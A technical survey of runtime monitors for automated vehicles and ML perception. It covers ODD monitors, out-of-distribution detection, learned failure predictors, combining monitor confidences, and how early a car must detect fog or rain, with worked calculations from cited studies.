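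Other vehicles can provide more varied viewpoints. An oncoming car has the low sun behind it when the motorway car has it in front, and a car from another manufacturer may run a different perception network. Castelino and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, propose a monitor that collects the object lists which connected vehicles and roadside units already broadcast in a standard format. Where their ranges overlap, the monitor merges the lists into a common model of the scene and compares each vehicle's list with it. If three sources report a pedestrian and one car doesn't, that car has probably missed the pedestrian.

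This concept's inventors have not yet evaluated it. They plan to simulate traffic, insert faults such as a missed road user, and see whether the monitor finds them. They expect delays to be a problem because messages arrive at different rates and vary in age. A car at 30 m/s moves 15 m in half a second, so the monitor may fail to match two reports of the same object. Excluding slow messages would help, but might exclude the one report that mattered.

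Castelino and colleagues consider it essential that the confidence values in the messages reflect adverse conditions at the sender. The sender therefore has to judge how well its own perception is working in the present weather, which is the same problem the receiving car has. Several cars in one fog bank may all miss the same lorry, and on an empty road at night there may be no other car to send a message.

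Castelino and colleagues require a monitor to be independent in the sense that it must not disturb the system it observes, either by changing its behaviour or by using its computing time. A roadside computer easily meets this requirement but can observe only what the vehicles transmit, while an on-board monitor has access to more data but shares the vehicle's resources. They favour combining the two. This kind of independence does not prevent shared errors, since a roadside computer running the same network on the same image would repeat every mistake.

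### How much dependence costs

For a safety calculation, a monitor is independent of perception if it misses exits from the operational design domain no more often when perception is wrong than when it is right. One answer to Titelbaum's question about the dipstick is therefore that it must be as likely to reveal an empty tank when the gauge is stuck as when the gauge is working.

Suppose the motorway car is outside its ODD 1% of the time, and that perception errs during 20% of that time. Without a monitor, the car is outside with a wrong symbol for 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2% of all driving time. The share that remains undetected is

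P(outside) × P(error | outside) × P(monitor misses | outside and error)

Now compare two monitors, each of which catches 90% of the time outside on average.

| Monitor | Catches when perception errs | Catches when perception is right | Average | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.02% |
| Dependent | 50% | 100% | 90% | 0.1% |

The dependent monitor catches every exit that does not harm perception but only half of those that do, so it is less reliable when the car needs it more. Because 20% of exits harm perception, its average detection rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 100% = 90%, the same as the other monitor's. Yet it leaves five times as many undetected errors, which amount to an hour in 1,000 hours of driving instead of 12 minutes.

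This is the worst a monitor with a 90% average can do with these numbers, because all its misses already occur when perception errs. If perception erred during only 10% of the time outside the domain, a monitor with the same average could miss every error. It could also miss only harmless exits, and so miss no errors. We can therefore infer very little about safety from the average alone.

Developers have to measure the catch rate on cases where the car was outside its ODD and perception was wrong. If each test case is a single moment, only one exit in five qualifies under the figures above, so developers need about 500 test exits to get 100 usable cases. With 100 cases, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. Developers also have to know that perception was wrong in each case, which requires labels or a reference instrument that the car won't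 have in service.

The benefit of adding a second monitor also depends on whether its misses are related to those of the independent monitor. If they were unrelated, and the second monitor also caught 90% of the errors, the two together would leave 0.002%. If both relied on the same camera picture, the second might add almost nothing.

### Conditions that nobody listed

So far the difficulty has been getting values for the conditions in the ODD. Suppose the motorway car had a perfect, independent source for all five. The monitor would then always be right about whether the car was inside its ODD, but "lane clear" could still be false.

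For example, the aircraft's own shadow misled the taxiing network TaxiNet. A monitor that returned "inside" on a sunny afternoon would have evaluated the specification correctly. Better sensors for time, cloud and rain would not have helped, because the specification included no condition on shadows.

Sellars faced a related problem with the light in the necktie shop. By "standard conditions" he means "conditions in which things look what they are", and he adds that people ordinarily specify them with a vague, open-ended list. An engineer could likewise define the ODD as all the conditions in which "lane clear" is true whenever the software outputs it. The promise would then hold by definition, but a monitor would have nothing to measure. The monitor needs a fixed list of conditions, and with such a list the promise can turn out to be false.

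Castelino and colleagues include unanticipated operating conditions among the causes of faults in even well-specified systems. Comparing sensors can reveal some of these faults even if no one has listed their causes in advance. A lidar supplies its own light, so a shadow that misleads a camera may not affect the lidar's output, and the two would disagree. But an unfamiliar object, such as a lorry lying on its side, may be missing from the training data of both networks, so comparing them may not reveal the fault. Software can also check whether an image is unlike the training data, which doesn't require a list of causes either.

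In the calculation above, an unlisted condition adds errors that even a perfect monitor of the listed conditions cannot reduce. If such a condition holds for 0.1% of driving time and perception errs during 20% of that, the symbol is wrong for another 0.02% of driving time. That is as much as the independent monitor left undetected for all the listed conditions together.

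## Monitors that detect when a system has left its domain

An ODD monitor for the motorway car evaluates five written conditions. None of them covers a lorry lying on its side, so the monitor cannot react to one. Developers can add monitors that examine the camera image or the values the network computes from it. Dependable-systems engineers developed ODD monitors and machine learning researchers developed most of the others, so the terms do not fit together well. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) try to organise them in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

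### Three sets of images

Dario and colleagues compare three sets of possible inputs to a network. For the motorway car, the inputs are camera images.

- The ODD contains the images recorded in conditions that the specification allows.
- The in-distribution set contains the images that could have come from the same source as the training data.
- The model scope contains the images on which the network's output is correct.

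An image can belong to some of these sets and not to others, as these invented cases show:

| Image | In the ODD? | Like the training data? | Network correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic in clear air | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty road, visibility 140 m | No | No | Yes |
| First drive on red asphalt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lorry lying on its side | Yes | No | No |
| Grey car against grey concrete | Yes | Yes | No |

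Dario and colleagues simplify this by placing the other two sets inside the ODD. Developers are supposed to collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified, and a network that happens to work outside the ODD should not be receiving images from there. This leaves three threats, with one type of monitor for each.

An ODD monitor checks for operating conditions outside the ODD. It usually applies fixed rules, which engineers can verify and certify, to measurements such as position or rainfall. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks for images that the ODD allows but that differ from the training data, perhaps because the training set covered only part of the ODD. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the network is failing, including on images like those in the training data. The first two can run before the network does, but the third needs the network's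 internal values or output.

By this classification, most published "OOD detectors" are out-of-model-scope monitors, because they use values from inside the network. An unusual value may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Dario and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate such monitors by whether they detect the network's errors.

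### All three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each type for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, in clear daylight without fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway and within limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and up to 4° to either side, with a descent angle between 2.2° and 3.8°.

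The images came from LARD, a data set whose synthetic images were generated with Google Earth Studio. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) were inside the cone, which shows how much of a training set can fall outside an ODD. The researchers discarded the rest. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 new runways, and some of these images were from outside the cone.

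The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. In flight, satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply these values, but here they came from data stored with each image. LARD has no weather data, so the monitor could not check for fog or rain.

The OOD monitor computed each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected an image if any of the four was more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

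To build the out-of-model-scope monitor, the researchers collected the network's last-layer values for every correct detection in training. They divided these into groups and enclosed each group in a box spanning its smallest to largest value in every dimension. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a detection's values lie outside all the boxes.

An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least 70% of the total area they covered. Three metrics describe a monitor, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected. The last column below can be calculated from the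 others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors together caught about half of the errors (48%). But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images was 17.7%, down from 20.2% without the monitors. They also take the fact that the monitors' separate gains nearly add up as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but this is weak evidence because unrelated random filters would produce the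 same pattern.

Only the model-scope monitor did clearly better than chance, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images. The ODD monitor scored poorly because the network was wrong almost as often on images inside the cone (19.6%) as on those outside it (22.4%). This doesn't mean the monitor is faulty, since an aircraft outside the cone is outside the ODD whether or not the network finds the runway.

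In a second test, the researchers damaged the images with excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three strengths. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. At the highest brightness, the network was wrong on 60.5% of images. The OOD monitor let none of these through, but only because it rejected every image, including those the network got right.

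In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71% of images, but the OOD monitor rejected 95%. Stopping is correct because the ODD excludes fog, and the image statistics substituted for the missing weather data. Frosted blur was more worrying because, at medium strength, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the OOD and model-scope monitors together accepted most of those (27.5% of all images).

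The model-scope monitor did badly on damaged images in general. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. The monitor becomes less reliable just when perception does because, as Dario and colleagues point out, it relies on the same network that the noise disturbs. They conclude that the availability these monitors allow is still too low for safety-critical systems.

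### Monitors compiled from a written ODD

Software can generate an ODD monitor from a description of the ODD. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) reports that engineers at the German Aerospace Center write the ODD in a dedicated language, and software translates it into RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams in real time. Together with the center, RTLola's developers have also integrated the language into ARTIS, the center's drone fleet, according to a profile of Hazem Torfah, one of the developers, in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*.

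An RTLola program has input streams, which carry measurements, and output streams, which the program computes from them. A trigger raises an alarm when a condition on the streams becomes true. In simplified notation, the visibility condition of the motorway car might become:

- input: visibility
- output, once per second: mean visibility = average of visibility over the last 5 seconds, or 0 if no reading arrived
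- trigger: mean visibility < 150 m, with the message "visibility below ODD limit"

The default of 0 makes a dead sensor raise the alarm. The averaging prevents a single bad reading from stopping the car, but it also delays the alarm. If visibility drops suddenly from 400 m to 90 m, the average falls below 150 m only after about four seconds, and the car has driven at least 120 m by then. Using the minimum instead of the average would raise the alarm within a second but cause more false alarms.

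Compiling the monitor from the document that regulators have read has practical advantages. The monitor stays consistent with the document as long as the translation is correct, every alarm identifies the condition that failed, and the compiled rules contain no learned components.

The monitor's inputs may well come from learned models, though. A drone can get its position, height and speed from navigation instruments, and wind or rain from a weather sensor or a ground station, but checking "no pedestrian within 150 m" requires a detector. The center's engineers also check image statistics such as brightness, and Dario and colleagues modelled their OOD monitor on that work.

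Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could supply data on conditions that no dedicated sensor measures. A developer could ask one whether an image shows roadworks, without collecting thousands of labelled pictures of cones. The answer would still depend on the camera, so glare could make both the answer and the "lane clear" symbol unreliable.

Cluitmans notes that compiled monitors have a more basic limit, because somebody has to know the ODD beforehand and be able to measure it in operation.

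### Monitors learned from simulated failures

Engineers often know exactly what a system must do, but not the conditions in which its network allows it to do so. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, use a toolkit called VerifAI to find those conditions by simulation. The method has five steps:

1. Describe the range of possible environments in Scenic, a programming language for scenes, and simulate the whole system in many samples from it.
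2. Keep only the quantities that the real system can observe reliably in operation.
3. Cut each run into short windows and label each window by whether the system violates its safety requirement soon afterwards.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the window. This classifier is the monitor.
5. Simulate the system with the monitor, collect false alarms and missed violations, and use these counterexamples to improve the monitor.

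In 2021 Torfah and colleagues only proposed the last step. They later developed a method around it, which Cluitmans describes along with their definition of an ODD. Let σ be a sequence of observations, φ the safety requirement and d the number of steps to look ahead. Then

ODD = {σ : for every run τ with obs(τ) = σ, every continuation of τ by d steps satisfies φ}

where obs(τ) is what the system observes during the run τ. This differs from SAE International's definition, because it makes the ODD a fact about how the system behaves, which engineers have to discover, and not a record of what the manufacturer intends.

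Because the definition covers every run, a sequence of observations is outside the ODD if both a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce it. The fewer quantities a system can observe, the smaller its ODD, even if the network stays the same. A real monitor only approximates the ODD, since nobody can simulate every run.

Torfah and colleagues tried the method on TaxiNet, the taxiing network in which Fremont and colleagues had found the shadow problem. They ran 500 simulations in which the aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. For each window, they skipped five time steps, looked at the next ten, and labelled the window safe if the requirement held in at least eight of them.

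They chose a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions such as "is it after noon?". An exact match to the data was not feasible, because the simulations were noisy and even a coarse division of the observations gave 16 × 6 × 4 × 8 × 2 = 6,144 combinations of hour, cloud type, rain level, starting position and skid marks. They also weighted the training to favor false alarms over missed dangerous situations.

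The first tree used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow is in the image. The tree had no information about shadows, so the time of day and the weather served as a proxy for them.

With this monitor, the aircraft still strayed near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway, where long black skid marks cover the centreline. The researchers then gave the tree information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on a marked stretch, and a simple controller standing in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back. TaxiNet took over again once the stretch ended. The case study shows that the method can find real causes of failure, but not how many it would miss, because Torfah and colleagues report only example runs and no rates of missed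 violations or false alarms.

Restricting the monitor to observable quantities keeps it usable outside the simulator. A monitor trained on the aircraft's true distance from the centreline, which the simulator stores, would predict failures very well, but an aircraft that needs TaxiNet does not have that value. Torfah and colleagues also advise against using some quantities that the aircraft can observe. They suggest basing the monitor on the weather and the time of day, and not on the camera images or TaxiNet's own output, because these may be unreliable in exactly the situations that matter.

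This advice is hard to apply to skid marks. The simulator can report where they are, but a real aircraft would need a recent survey of the runway or a camera. If it used the camera, the monitor would again share a data source with the network.

Cluitmans later tested the approach by training decision trees to predict collisions between a moving car and a parked one in three simulated scenarios of increasing complexity. In the simple scenario, the monitor allowed very few collisions and raised alarms at a stable rate. In the complex ones, the trees overfitted, matching chance patterns in the training data, and raised far more alarms than there were collisions to prevent. Torfah and colleagues have also combined the outputs of several trees by voting.

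Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, replace the single boundary with a choice among several controllers. One lane-keeping network may be better in rain and another at night. For each controller c and context ξ, which is a list of numbers describing such things as the weather and the hour, the monitor estimates the probability of a safety violation as

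P(violation | c, ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · ξ))

where θ_c is a list of weights learned from trial runs. The monitor selects the controller with the lowest risk, and switches to a verified fail-safe controller if it can trust none of them. In two simulated driving scenarios this was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the context.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also prove a bound on how much riskier the learned choice can be than the best possible one, but the bound assumes that the formula is right. If time of day is a single number, the formula can only make risk rise or fall steadily through the day. It could not represent a shadow that causes trouble at 2 pm but not at noon or in the evening, unless the designers thought to add a suitable quantity to the context.

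### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

Learned monitors of this kind still depend on a list of observations, so one that tracks only weather and time would miss an overturned lorry. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection does not need such a list. A common method, the Mahalanobis score, takes the network's features for an image, which are the values in the layer just before the output, and measures how far they are from those of the training data.

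Suppose the network sorts images into the classes "lane clear" and "lane blocked". The developer runs all the training images through it, records the list of features e(x) for each image x, and computes the mean μ_c of each class c. The developer also computes the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The score of a new image is

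s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

which is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the usual variation. The monitor rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold.

In a simple example, two features vary independently with variances of 1 and 9, and the class means are (2, 0) for "clear" and (−2, 0) for "blocked".

| Features of the new image | Squared distance to "clear" | Squared distance to "blocked" | Score |
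|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 0²/1 + 6²/9 = 4 | 4²/1 + 6²/9 = 20 | −4 |
| (5, 0) | 3²/1 + 0²/9 = 9 | 7²/1 + 0²/9 = 49 | −9 |

If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of images from a class lie within a squared distance of 6 from its mean. With a threshold of −6, the monitor accepts the first image and rejects the second, although the second is closer to the "clear" mean by ordinary distance. This is because the second feature varies a lot in normal driving, so a large value there is less unusual.

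Another popular score is the network's highest class probability. People use it because a network should be unsure about strange images. This score would reverse the ranking and mark (2, 6) as the more suspicious image. The point (5, 0) is further from "blocked" than any typical "clear" image, so a classifier fitted to these two classes would be more confident about it than about (2, 6).

### Whether unfamiliar images are the ones that fail

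A developer who wants to support "lane clear" cares about unfamiliar images mainly because the network may be wrong on them. In 2023 Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argued that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error. As Dario and colleagues summarise the finding, a network can succeed on images unlike its training data and fail on images like it, so out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is at best a rough guide to the network's errors. For example, the monitor flags red asphalt even though the network handles it correctly, but doesn't flag the grey car on grey concrete that the network misses.

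Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores do not even measure unfamiliarity, because a network learns only the features that separate its training classes, and these may be useless for recognising anything else.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, its features for them almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image with probability 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the features lack the information that separates dogs from cats.

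The Mahalanobis score may miss unfamiliar images even when the features contain the information needed to detect them. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most informative combinations of features, detection with the score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

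Scores based on confidence do not separate uncertainty about an image's class from uncertainty about its origin. A familiar photograph that contains two kinds of object has no single right label, so the network gives it low confidence, while an unfamiliar texture can get high confidence. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

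Li, Lu and colleagues then went through the remedies that other researchers had proposed:

- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train the network to be unsure about a collection of strange images. This improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions, such as noisy pictures. A car needs that accuracy in bad weather.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network that had cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class went on to recognise bottles and cans as strange, but not hamsters, which resemble the porcupines it knew.
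- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** This shrinks as the training set grows, although the number of strange things in the world does not.
- **Larger networks.** These do better, but even one that its developers had trained on internet-scale data left more than 5% of the error on a hard test beyond the reach of any score based on its features.

Another approach is to model the familiar images directly and reject any image with a low probability p(x). Li, Lu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to object that whether an image comes from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), and a model of familiar images gives only the denominator. A rare but legitimate scene and a dangerous one can both have a low p(x).

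One defence of OOD detection is to redefine what it should detect. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the usual definition and also one that covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under the second definition, a detector would not need to flag red asphalt if the network handles it. This answers Guérin and colleagues' objection, but it makes the task nearly the same as finding the edge of the model scope, and benchmarks that label images only by their origin no longer measure success.

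Developers can also build monitors that don't use the network's features. Dario and colleagues' four image statistics don't depend on what the runway detector learned, so they avoid the dog-and-cat problem. The Bayes argument still applies to them, and the frosted images show that a badly damaged image can have ordinary statistics.

The remaining dispute is theoretical. In 2022 Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) develops the results. One necessary condition is that

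inf R = (1 − π) · inf R_in + π · inf R_out

Here π is the share of unfamiliar inputs in operation, R is the overall error rate, and R_in and R_out are the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. "Inf" is the lowest rate that any available rule can reach. The algorithm is not given π, so a single rule has to be nearly optimal for every value of π.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a network was trained only on dry roads, and a sheet of ice looks exactly like dry asphalt to its camera. A rule that accepts such images makes no errors on dry roads, and a rule that rejects them makes none on ice, so the right-hand side is zero. No single rule can do both, so the left-hand side is above zero and the task is not learnable. A sensor that distinguishes ice from asphalt would help, but more images from the same camera would not.

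Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. In a simple setting with finitely many inputs and one familiar class, an algorithm can learn to detect them only if it can choose from almost every possible rule. Otherwise, its rules cannot separate some set of unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such impossibility results are highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples must suffice in every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This answers the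 claim of impossibility but is less helpful for certifying a monitor, because a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know how many examples are enough.

### Combining several imperfect monitors

A verifier's proof usually depends on more than one assumption. For the motorway car, "lane clear" must be true when the software outputs it (A₁), and the brakes must slow the car by at least 6 m/s every second (A₂). Each assumption can have its own monitor, and the car's software must then combine the monitors' results to determine whether the proof applies now.

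Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a way to get one. Developers first prove that the system is safe if a logical formula over the assumptions holds, which here is "A₁ and A₂". They then build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it on recorded data. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments when it outputs 0.9, the assumption holds in about 90%. Finally they multiply:

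M = M₁ × M₂

With confidences of 0.95 in the symbol and 0.90 in the brakes, the combined confidence is 0.855.

The multiplication comes with a guarantee under three conditions. The calibration error of each monitor must be at most a known amount, e₁ or e₂, at every level of confidence. Given the combined confidence, the two assumptions must be independent of each other. And once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence must add no further information about its assumption. Then, whenever the combined confidence is x,

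P(A₁ and A₂ | M = x) ≥ (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

as long as x is larger than both errors. The reasoning is short. Neither confidence can exceed 1, so if their product is x, neither is below x. Each assumption therefore holds with a probability of at least x minus its error, and independence allows multiplying the two.

The guarantee is much weaker than the combined confidence that the monitor outputs. With calibration errors of 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.855 guarantees only 0.805 × 0.805 ≈ 65%. Even perfect calibration would guarantee only 0.855² ≈ 73%, because the bound depends only on the product of the two monitors' confidences, not on their individual values.

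The proof makes the system safe whenever both assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as both assumptions holding. The combined confidence therefore overstates the chance of safety by no more than it overstates the chance that the assumptions hold. It may understate safety, because a system can stay safe when an assumption fails, as when a car with weak brakes completes a trip without crashing. To bound the average error in both directions, Ruchkin and colleagues also need broken assumptions to lead to failures most of the time.

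They tested the method on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, both with neural network controllers and two monitors. The figures are the average gap between the confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes:

| | First monitor alone | Second monitor alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0.285 | 0.241 | 0.129 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.107 |

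The product was much better than either monitor for the car, but barely better than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle. For both vehicles, it still overstated safety by about 0.18 in its worst confidence range. The more cautious rule of squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car.

Calibration, like the measured conformance of a perception contract, carries over only to conditions similar to those in the recorded data. Multiplying the confidences does not extend it to other conditions.

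Ruchkin and colleagues expect the independence condition to be conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when two assumptions must both hold and share a cause of failure, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is the safe direction. If each holds 90% of the time, both hold 81% of the time when they are independent and up to 90% when they fail together. In the worst case, they never fail at the same time, and both still hold 80% of the time.

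Redundant sensors give less protection when a shared cause can disable them together. Suppose the proof needs only one of two sensors to work, a camera or a lidar, and each fails 10% of the time. Combining these probabilities as if the failures were independent gives a 1% risk of losing both. But if fog causes all the failures, disabling both sensors at once, the risk is 10%.

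## Detecting an exit early enough to act

Fog that disables the camera and the lidar together also removes the information the motorway car needs to stop safely. A minimal risk manoeuvre takes several seconds of driving, during which the car still uses the same perception symbols to locate its lane and detect anything standing in it. If the monitor detects an exit only after those symbols have become unreliable, the car has to stop without fully reliable information about the lane ahead.

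*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes three things that can happen when an automated vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. The vehicle can hand over control as planned, detect the boundary and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, or miss the boundary and drive on. A manoeuvre that starts at a detected boundary should work, because the vehicle plans it while still inside the ODD. A vehicle that misses the boundary may drive well enough for a while, but if a component then fails, a safe stop "could be a matter of luck", because nobody designed the vehicle to stop in those conditions.

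ISO 34503 and the EU regulation both expect the system to anticipate exits, but neither specifies a distance, so engineers have to calculate one.

### How far ahead the car must detect fog

The proof about "lane clear" assumed that the car brakes at 6 m/s². A planned stop is usually gentler, and the EU rules aim for no more than 4 m/s² in a minimal risk manoeuvre. With a delay of one second before braking, a car at speed v needs a distance of

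d(v) = v × 1 + v² / (2 × 4)

At 30 m/s, the stopping distance is 30 + 900/8 = 142.5 m, and the stop takes 1 + 30/4 = 8.5 seconds. The 150 m that "lane clear" covers is only 7.5 m longer than the stopping distance, a margin the vehicle travels in a quarter of a second at that speed.

Now suppose that visibility is 80 m inside a fog bank ahead. If the car enters at 30 m/s and a stationary lorry appears 80 m away, the car travels 30 m before it brakes and has 50 m left. It hits the lorry at √(900 − 2 × 4 × 50) ≈ 22.4 m/s, or 80 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² would only reduce this to 62 km/h.

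To be able to stop within 80 m, the car must enter the fog more slowly. The highest safe speed follows from setting d(v) to 80:

v + v²/8 = 80
v² + 8v − 640 = 0
v = (−8 + √(64 + 2,560)) / 2 ≈ 21.6 m/s

The car travels 30 m during the delay and (30² − 21.6²)/8 ≈ 54 m while braking from 30 to 21.6 m/s, so it has to detect the fog about 84 m before reaching it.

This assumes the monitor raises the alarm immediately. If it averaged visibility over five seconds, the alarm would come about 120 m later, so the sensor would have to measure the fog from 204 m away. A lidar can't do this, but a camera or a roadside sensor might.

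Slowing down is enough only if the car also has a symbol for the shorter distance, such as "lane clear for 80 m". The motorway car has no such symbol, and its ODD requires 150 m of visibility, so it has to stop before the fog and needs the full 142.5 m. Stopping there would leave it in a motorway lane just where the drivers behind it are about to lose visibility, which is a good reason to give it the second symbol.

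The car has a separate fog detector in case the network mistakes grey fog for empty road and keeps outputting "lane clear". Fog hides part of the next 150 m before the car reaches it, so if the software stopped outputting "lane clear" at that point, the car would begin to brake in time and, in principle, would not need the detector.

### How much notice an exit gives

The end of the motorway is on the map and the time of sunset is in an almanac, so a car can plan for both before it sets out. If the sun sets in 30 minutes and the trip takes 40, the planner can choose an earlier place to stop or refuse the trip. The remaining errors are small and easy to allow for.

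Rain usually builds up. If it is falling at 1.5 mm per hour and increasing by 0.2 mm per hour every minute, it reaches the 2.5 mm limit in ISO's example after five minutes. In the meantime the car can reduce its speed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate the speed limit from a cautious formula for the stopping distance:

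D = (v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a

Here ρ is the response time, a is the acceleration the car might have until it responds, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is gravity. Yu and colleagues set D equal to the distance at which the lidar can detect an object in the present rain, and solve for the speed v. Rain lowers this speed limit both by weakening the lidar's echoes and by leaving a film of water that reduces friction. With a lidar range of 100 m, a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a coefficient of friction of 0.45, the limit is about 23.8 m/s. If the tyres would start to float on the water at a lower speed, that speed becomes the limit.

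*Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles at the boundaries of the operational design domain* (Guo, 2025) uses a similar comparison, for cameras, to define the boundary itself. The car is inside its ODD while its braking distance is shorter than its detection distance, so it can get back inside by slowing down. But the comparison only covers objects that the car detects too late. If glare makes a network miss a pedestrian at every distance, the car is probably much less safe at 20 m/s than the comparison suggests.

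Sudden exits have no trend to extrapolate. A lorry in the next lane can cover the windscreen with spray in a fraction of a second. The car can still use its last view of the lane. If "lane clear" was true just before the spray, the next 150 m contained no obstacle, and the car needs 142.5 m to stop. It can therefore stop within that distance if it recognises the loss of vision within a quarter of a second, or within a second and a half if it brakes at 6 m/s². It would need a map and motion sensors to stay in its lane, and the reasoning fails if something moves into the lane during the stop.

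### Forecasting the next few seconds

A monitor for gradual exits can calculate the probability that the car will soon be outside. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, set out a method for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. Let G be the measured ODD variables, 𝒢 the set of values inside the ODD, and D the data collected up to time t. At every step the software computes

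q = P(G at step t + k is not in 𝒢 | D)

In the example, k is ten steps of half a second, so the forecast reaches five seconds ahead. The forecast must cover at least the driver's reaction time and a safety buffer. The car issues a standard warning if q exceeds a lower threshold and a critical warning if it exceeds a higher one. After a critical warning, the software compares the expected results of automated and manual driving. It asks the driver to take over if manual driving is expected to go better, and otherwise switches to an emergency mode that stops the car.

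For conditions that change little in a few seconds, they suggest a random walk with noise:

measured value = true value + measurement noise
true value = previous true value + random change

Suppose the true visibility changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 m per step, and that the measurement noise and the uncertainty about the present value are also 10 m each. The variances add up to 10 × 10² + 10² + 10² = 1,200, so the forecast has a standard deviation of about 35 m. With thresholds of 10% and 30%, the monitor would behave as follows:

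| Estimated visibility now | Probability of less than 150 m in five seconds | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 0.2% | None |
| 200 m | 7% | None |
| 180 m | 19% | Standard |
| 160 m | 39% | Critical |

A random walk has no trend, so the most likely visibility in five seconds is the current one. The probability of an exit therefore reaches 50% only when the estimate has fallen to 150 m, and a critical threshold above 50% would produce alarms only after the exit. Adding a trend to the model would give earlier warnings in thickening fog.

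No such model would predict a fog bank. In clear air with 400 m of visibility, a fall below 150 m is more than seven standard deviations away, so its forecast probability is practically zero. Ríos Insua and colleagues add an alert for observations that had a very low forecast probability, but that alert comes after the change.

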